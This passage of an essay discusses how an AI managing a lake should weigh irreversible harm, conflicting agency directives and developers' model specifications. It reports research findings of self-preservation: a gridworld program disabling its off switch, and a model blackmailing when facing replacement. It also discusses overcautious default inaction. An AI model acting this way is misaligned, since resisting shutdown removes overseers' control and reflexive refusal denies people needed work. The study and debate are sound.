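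The formula is close to Sunstein's idea of irreversibility as lost flexibility, but it leaves out uniqueness because it counts every state equally. Its result also depends on how many states the AI's model includes. If the model has ten possible doses instead of one, and the dose can only increase, there are twelve states. Giving the largest dose now rules out ten of them and losing the lake rules out eleven, so full treatment looks almost as bad as the lake's death. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but the two authorities at the lake disagree about those weights.

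### Three baselines

The choice of baseline determines whether an AI only avoids causing irreversible harm or also tries to prevent it. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines: the world's starting state, the world as it would be if the AI had never acted, and the world as it would be if the AI had acted as it did until now but did nothing at this step.

They tested these in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the program has to reach a goal elsewhere. It can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, the program took the dish. If the person had eaten the sushi, many states in which the dish still existed would have become unreachable, and the program would have been penalized for something it didn't cause. Krakovna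 and colleagues call taking the dish in this way *interference*.

Measuring the program's effects against a world where it never acted prevents interference, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But it creates another problem, called *offsetting*. In the next test, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off the end, and the program earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase breaks in the world where the program never acted, so the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to return the world to that baseline.

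| Test | Starting state | Never acted | Did nothing at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Takes the person's food | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase on a belt | Saves the vase | Saves it, then lets it break | Saves the vase |
| Box in the way | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable |

These results are for relative reachability with the discount. Without the discount, the program that compared the world with never having acted also saved the vase for good, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and therefore left no penalty to offset. Measuring against doing nothing at the current step worked in all three tests, but it needed a forecast of delayed effects. Without the forecast, a program could put a vase on a belt, wait for it to fall and receive no penalty.

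A fourth test had a more worrying result for anyone who wants to keep control of such a system. The program could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. It did so when it was penalised only for losing options, compared with a world in which it had never acted. This is probably because the program has more options when it is on than when it is off, so avoiding shutdown brought no penalty. Versions that penalised every change, including gains, left the switch alone. However, Krakovna and colleagues noted that these versions also make it harder for a program to do good, because they penalise improvements too.

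The experiments are proofs of concept, and the researchers did not regard the method as a complete solution. They computed how easily the program could get from every state to every other and used a perfect simulator to work out the baseline, neither of which is possible for a real lake. Alexander Turner and colleagues built on the first version of the paper to develop a later measure, attainable utility. It replaces states with goals and averages how much an action changes the program's ability to pursue each one. Attainable utility did about as well as relative reachability in these tests. It might suit the lake better, because the goals could include each authority's mandate, and an action would then score badly if it left the AI unable to serve one of them later.

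### A landowner's drain and a half-finished treatment

The three-state lake shows what each baseline means for an environmental AI that controls both the gates and the dosing pumps. In one situation, a landowner is about to drain the untreated lake through a gate that the AI could close and later reopen. In the other, a treatment is half finished and the lake now depends on the pumps, so it will die if the AI switches them off. Without any treatment, it would already have died. The table gives d for each choice.

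| Baseline | Landowner: leave gate open | Landowner: close gate | Treatment: continue | Treatment: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| AI never acted, or does nothing at this step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI keeps to the plan its operators approved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

If the baseline is the starting state, restraint becomes a goal the AI must pursue. It closes the gate against the landowner and keeps the pumps running. It would also have to keep intervening against both people and natural change. Many lakes slowly fill with sediment and turn into marsh, so an AI that tried to preserve a lake as it first found it would have a reason to dredge indefinitely.

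The zeros in the middle row show the opposite failure. The lake is lost in the baseline, so the AI gets no penalty for either losing or saving it. If the penalty counted gains as well as losses, saving the lake would score worse than losing it. The penalty would be 2/3 for closing the gate and 1/3 for continuing the treatment.

Stopping the treatment incurs no penalty in the middle row because "doing nothing" means letting the pumps stop. Krakovna and colleagues described a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so a program that compares its actions with doing nothing can spill coffee on the seats without penalty. They suggested following the road as a better baseline, though they thought it hard to define for every task. At the lake, the equivalent baseline is the plan the operators approved, which in the last row gives the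 AI a reason not to abandon the treatment halfway.

The same two situations separate the readings of precaution. Suppose the water authority orders the AI to close the gate, and the wildlife agency forbids it because the outflow feeds a marsh. On the protective reading, the AI closes the gate if losing the lake would be the worse harm. Restraint as a goal also favours closing it, since the AI can reopen the gate but may never be able to restore a drained lake. These two readings disagreed about the iron acetate, but here both favour intervention. Restraint as a limit does not break the tie, because closing the gate for a week is reversible, and if the AI leaves it open, the landowner, not the AI, drains the lake. On the procedural reading, the AI warns both authorities and asks whether the landowner has a permit, but this reading does not settle what it should do if the digger starts at noon.

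Now suppose the treatment is half finished when the wildlife agency orders the AI to stop and the water authority orders it to continue. Under both the protective reading and restraint as a goal, the AI should continue unless the remaining doses would do more lasting damage than the loss of the lake. Under restraint as a limit, the answer depends on whether switching off the pumps counts as causing the lake's death. It seems to, because the AI's own doses made the lake dependent on further doses. If so, restraint as a limit supports the wildlife agency before the first dose and the water authority after it, which gives the water authority a reason to start early.

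Public authorities often have to prevent other people from causing irreversible harm. The officials Trouwborst describes stopped a factory from poisoning a river, and few people would want them only to avoid poisoning it themselves. But officials who close a factory use powers that lawmakers gave them and that a court can review. An AI has no such power over a landowner unless somebody with authority over the landowner has delegated it. It therefore seems better for an AI to avoid causing irreversible harm itself, and to block other people's irreversible acts only under a valid order, which the precautionary principle does not provide.

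### What developers ask of their models

The guidance that AI developers publish for general-purpose models also mostly treats restraint as a limit on the model's own actions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude includes a few absolute prohibitions, which it describes as restrictions on what Claude does, not goals for Claude to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but the rule does not require it to always act to prevent one. The constitution also calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

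OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, explains that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This wording covers the model's own actions and does not include a general duty to stop harm by others.

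Mowshowitz (2026), who publishes as thezvi, compared the new and old versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under the new version, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test or a simulation. An AI running the lake's pumps could not justify poisoning a herd by saying it thought the lake was a training exercise. But OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz was sad about this change, though it may make little practical difference.

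OpenAI also warned against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The model should point out consequences that people may have overlooked and help them think again, but should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision already made. This counts against an AI that blocks the landowner because it expects everyone to be grateful later. Mowshowitz found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so two public agencies with conflicting directives have a place in it only if the operators give them one. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what a model should do in difficult cases. A conflict between two environmental agencies of equal rank would be a difficult case.

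The most explicit text on irreversible actions is in a specification that Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution. *SIGMA* describes their method, in which a model reads the specification, generates dilemmas that test its compliance, and grades its own answers. They tried several versions of the specification. In one, a model facing possibly irreversible consequences should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance, especially in unfamiliar situations ("If in doubt, don't"). It should usually raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline rather than intervene on its own. As a strict limit on its own actions, it should not undermine human oversight, even to prevent someone else from causing much greater harm.

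Under that version, a model should also raise its concerns before it begins a task, just as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should decline to start it, because stopping partway is worse. This is sensible, but it does not cover a treatment in which the conflict appears only after the first dose.

Another version replaces the explanations with long lists of rules, which give a bad result in the case of the half-finished treatment. The AI should prefer the more reversible of two approaches, even if it is less efficient, and should flag any action that people can't easily undo before it acts. But it should also obey instructions to stop promptly, without completing further steps, and this rule outranks the ones about irreversible harm. If the AI counted the wildlife agency among the bodies entitled to stop it, it would have to switch off the pumps at once and let the lake die. Another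 rule forbids actions whose results depend heavily on assumptions about the future that nobody can verify, which would rule out treating almost any lake. Zhang and colleagues probably had files and databases in mind, where stopping is usually harmless.

They found that a specification worked best when it balanced safety with helpfulness and explained its reasons. With such a specification, their method cut Qwen 3.6-27B's rate of unethical actions, such as blackmail, from 79.1% to 3.8% in tests where an email agent faced replacement. On another set of tasks, its score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8. The model had trained only on single exchanges that described dilemmas, so what it learned carried over to longer tasks with tools. However, none of those tests involved two legitimate authorities or an ecosystem, so the results may not extend to decisions such as whether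 to keep a pump running.

### Whether a missed opportunity comes back

In their specification, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that caution will sometimes mean giving up a real benefit. They accept this because "missed opportunities can usually be revisited while catastrophic errors cannot". This is true for most of what a general-purpose model does. For example, a model that declines to delete a database today can delete it tomorrow, so the owner loses only a day.

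Extinction is the clearest exception. At the 12.1% yearly decline that researchers found without removals, about 525 of every 1,000 spotted owls would be left after five years and about 275 after ten. Officials who did not act in the first year could still act in the fifth, but they would have about half as many birds, less genetic variety among them and more empty territory to refill. Once the last pair stopped breeding, officials could not act at all. Saying that a decision not to act can be "revisited" does not account for how the opportunity shrinks each year.

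The word "usually" is also a problem because it describes a single decision, while an AI follows a rule every time the decision comes up. Suppose a dying lake has a 90% chance of remaining treatable through each season. An AI that waits one season will usually get another opportunity to treat it. If it reasons the same way for ten seasons, the chance that the lake is still treatable falls to about 35%, even though the AI was right each season that it would probably get another opportunity.

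The principle behind the specification holds up better against this objection than the slogan "If in doubt, don't" does. The principle mainly distinguishes errors that people can recover from and errors that they can't, and a fatal delay is as irrecoverable as a fatal dose. Only the slogan tilts it towards inaction. A model that took the distinction seriously would sometimes have to act because it was in doubt.

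Reducing variance doesn't always mean holding back, either. In Hansson's example, if the three cases are equally likely, treating the lake and leaving it alone have the same variance. If scientists thought instead that the lake had a 30% chance of recovering by itself and that the treatment had a 10% chance of failing, leaving it alone would have more than twice the variance of treating it. Inaction seems to have lower variance mainly because people don't count its outcomes as the AI's results.

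A defender of the specification can reply that it was written for assistants that answer millions of ordinary requests. Cases like the owl are rare in that setting, and a simple rule that fails in a few of them may be better than a subtle one that a model can find reasons to ignore. This is a fair defence of the rule for a general-purpose model, but an AI whose whole job is to look after endangered species would meet the exceptions regularly.

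### Whether an AI should hold back more than an agency would

The most distinctive argument for making AI systems more cautious than human officials is that copies of a model tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's constitution, this is because every copy has the same weights. Suppose a hundred lakes each have a separate human manager, and each manager has an independent 10% chance of wrongly ordering a treatment that kills the lake. About ten lakes will die, and the chance of losing them all is practically zero. If copies of one model manage the lakes and share a 10% chance of the same mistake, the average loss is still ten lakes, but there is a 10% chance of losing all hundred, which would leave no healthy lake to learn from or to restock the others.

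The reply is that copies of a model also share mistakes of omission. If the model is too cautious, it will leave all hundred lakes untreated, and all those that needed treatment will die. Shared errors are therefore a reason not to apply any single policy, including restraint, to every lake at once. The operators could treat the lakes in stages, so that an error shows up in the first few, or use different models for different lakes. Staging is also a form of restraint, but much milder than refusing to treat.

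The risk from an AI's speed is simpler to address. An AI can empty its chemical tanks before anyone at either agency has read the email announcing the release, whereas an official who wants to dose a lake has to hire a boat first, which gives colleagues, journalists and courts time to object. Operators can remove most of this danger by limiting how much the AI's pumps release in a day, without any special doctrine of restraint. They may also have bought the system for its speed if an algal bloom can suffocate the fish in a weekend.

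The argument about forecasts is harder to answer. Zhang and colleagues' specification describes a model that often cannot check claims independently, gather more information, take time to reflect or consult trusted colleagues. Somebody may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. It may also reach a drastic conclusion through a series of plausible steps. An official has some of these weaknesses, but others can cross-examine an official, whereas an AI's forecast for a lake may come from a simulation that nobody at either agency understands.

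Some of this does not fit an environmental AI very well. A system with sensors throughout the lake may know more about the water than the officials do. Its operators can test its short-term forecasts, such as next month's oxygen levels, by having it publish them in advance and comparing them with what happens. This works much less well for a one-off event like the collapse of the lake, which is the most important thing to forecast. Someone can also deceive the AI into inaction, as the forged stop order showed. So the difficulty of checking forecasts is a reason to distrust the AI's predictions about what will happen whether it waits or acts.

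The biggest limit on these arguments is that most of them are about an AI acting on its own initiative. Zhang and colleagues' example is a model that discovers a huge financial fraud during a task and has to decide whether to step in. It would need to judge that the evidence was conclusive, that intervening was the best response and that its guidelines did not cover the situation, and it could be wrong about each. But when an AI adds iron acetate under the water authority's directive, officials with a mandate have already made the main judgement and will answer for it. The wildlife agency's officials have done the same for the opposite directive. An AI has good reason for extra restraint when no authority has ordered the action, as when it wants to block the landowner by itself. When two accountable bodies have issued conflicting directives, it is much less clear why the AI's weaknesses should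 favour one directive over the other.

The restraint may also be temporary. Zhang and colleagues' specification anticipates giving models more latitude as people develop better tools for sharing context and verifying claims. EU law similarly requires precautionary decisions to be reviewed. An operator who adopted stricter rules for an AI than for an agency could likewise state what evidence would justify relaxing them, such as several seasons of accurate forecasts.

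### Report the conflict, do nothing permanent and set a deadline

Instead of obeying one directive or doing nothing indefinitely, an AI can tell both authorities that their directives conflict, take only reversible measures, and set a deadline for a human to decide. Developers' guidance supports most of this. Anthropic's constitution encourages Claude to make its choices clear and reversible and to keep working while it waits for an answer. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from OpenAI's new text in which an agent pays routine invoices automatically but asks first if the recipient's bank details have changed, because a mistake at that step would be expensive.

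Reporting the conflict is the easiest part and has almost no drawbacks, but operators cannot assume a model will do it, since the models in Pandey's experiments usually did not. Those experiments involved matters such as databases, so they are only indirect evidence about lakes. Zhang and colleagues' method of building dilemmas would make a good test for an environmental AI. They had the model write pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody has authorised an action. A pair for the lake could have the same two directives and evidence, and differ only in whether the treatment has already begun. A model that stopped the pumps in both versions would be defaulting to inaction rather than responding to what is irreversible.

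Reversible measures, such as air pumps or a fence, can help. But a ban on treating the lake may be broad enough to cover air pumps, and using them would then disobey the wildlife agency, even though they are milder than the treatment. The AI should ask both authorities to approve the reversible measures, which they may find easier than agreeing on the treatment. If no reversible measure would help, the middle course is the same as waiting and does the same harm, and the AI should tell the authorities so.

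The length of the deadline depends on what the delay is for. Waiting for a study can bring new information about the lake. Waiting for a human decision usually brings none, but it gives somebody with authority a chance to settle the dispute or notice that the AI has made a mistake. That kind of delay should be short. Suppose the lake's chance of remaining treatable falls by 2% a week, there is a 70% chance that the treatment is needed and would work, and the authorities will order it in the end. On Hansson's scale, where the harm to the animals is 5, a week's delay means an average loss of about 0.1, and a delay of thirteen weeks means a loss of about 1.1. A week's delay is worth accepting for a human check, but thirteen weeks is too long unless the scientists will learn something in the meantime.

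If the AI leaves the lake alone when the deadline passes without a decision, the wildlife agency can get its way by not answering the AI's messages. The water authority can do the same if the AI's default is to treat the lake. The question could go to a minister or a court before the deadline, so that neither agency can win by staying silent. Alternatively, the operators could set the default for all their lakes in advance, using published thresholds for how likely the treatment is to work and how fast the lake is declining. Neither agency would know beforehand which side the default would favour at a particular lake, so both would have a reason to accept a fair one.

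In the landowner's case, the middle course works well if the AI already controls the gate. Closing it for two days while officials check the permit is reversible, and the landowner loses little. If the AI would have to break into the controls of the landowner's digger, it should only raise the alarm, because no authority has given it that power and breaking in would be trespass even if temporary.

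The half-finished treatment is the hardest case for the middle course, because the AI has no reversible option left. Each further dose can't be undone, and neither can the lake's death if the doses stop. The best the AI can do is give the smallest doses that keep the lake alive until somebody decides. The operators could avoid most of the problem by refusing to begin until both authorities had agreed when the treatment might stop, how to stop it safely and who could order a stop. The rules Norway and Finland agreed in advance for the Tana are a model for this.
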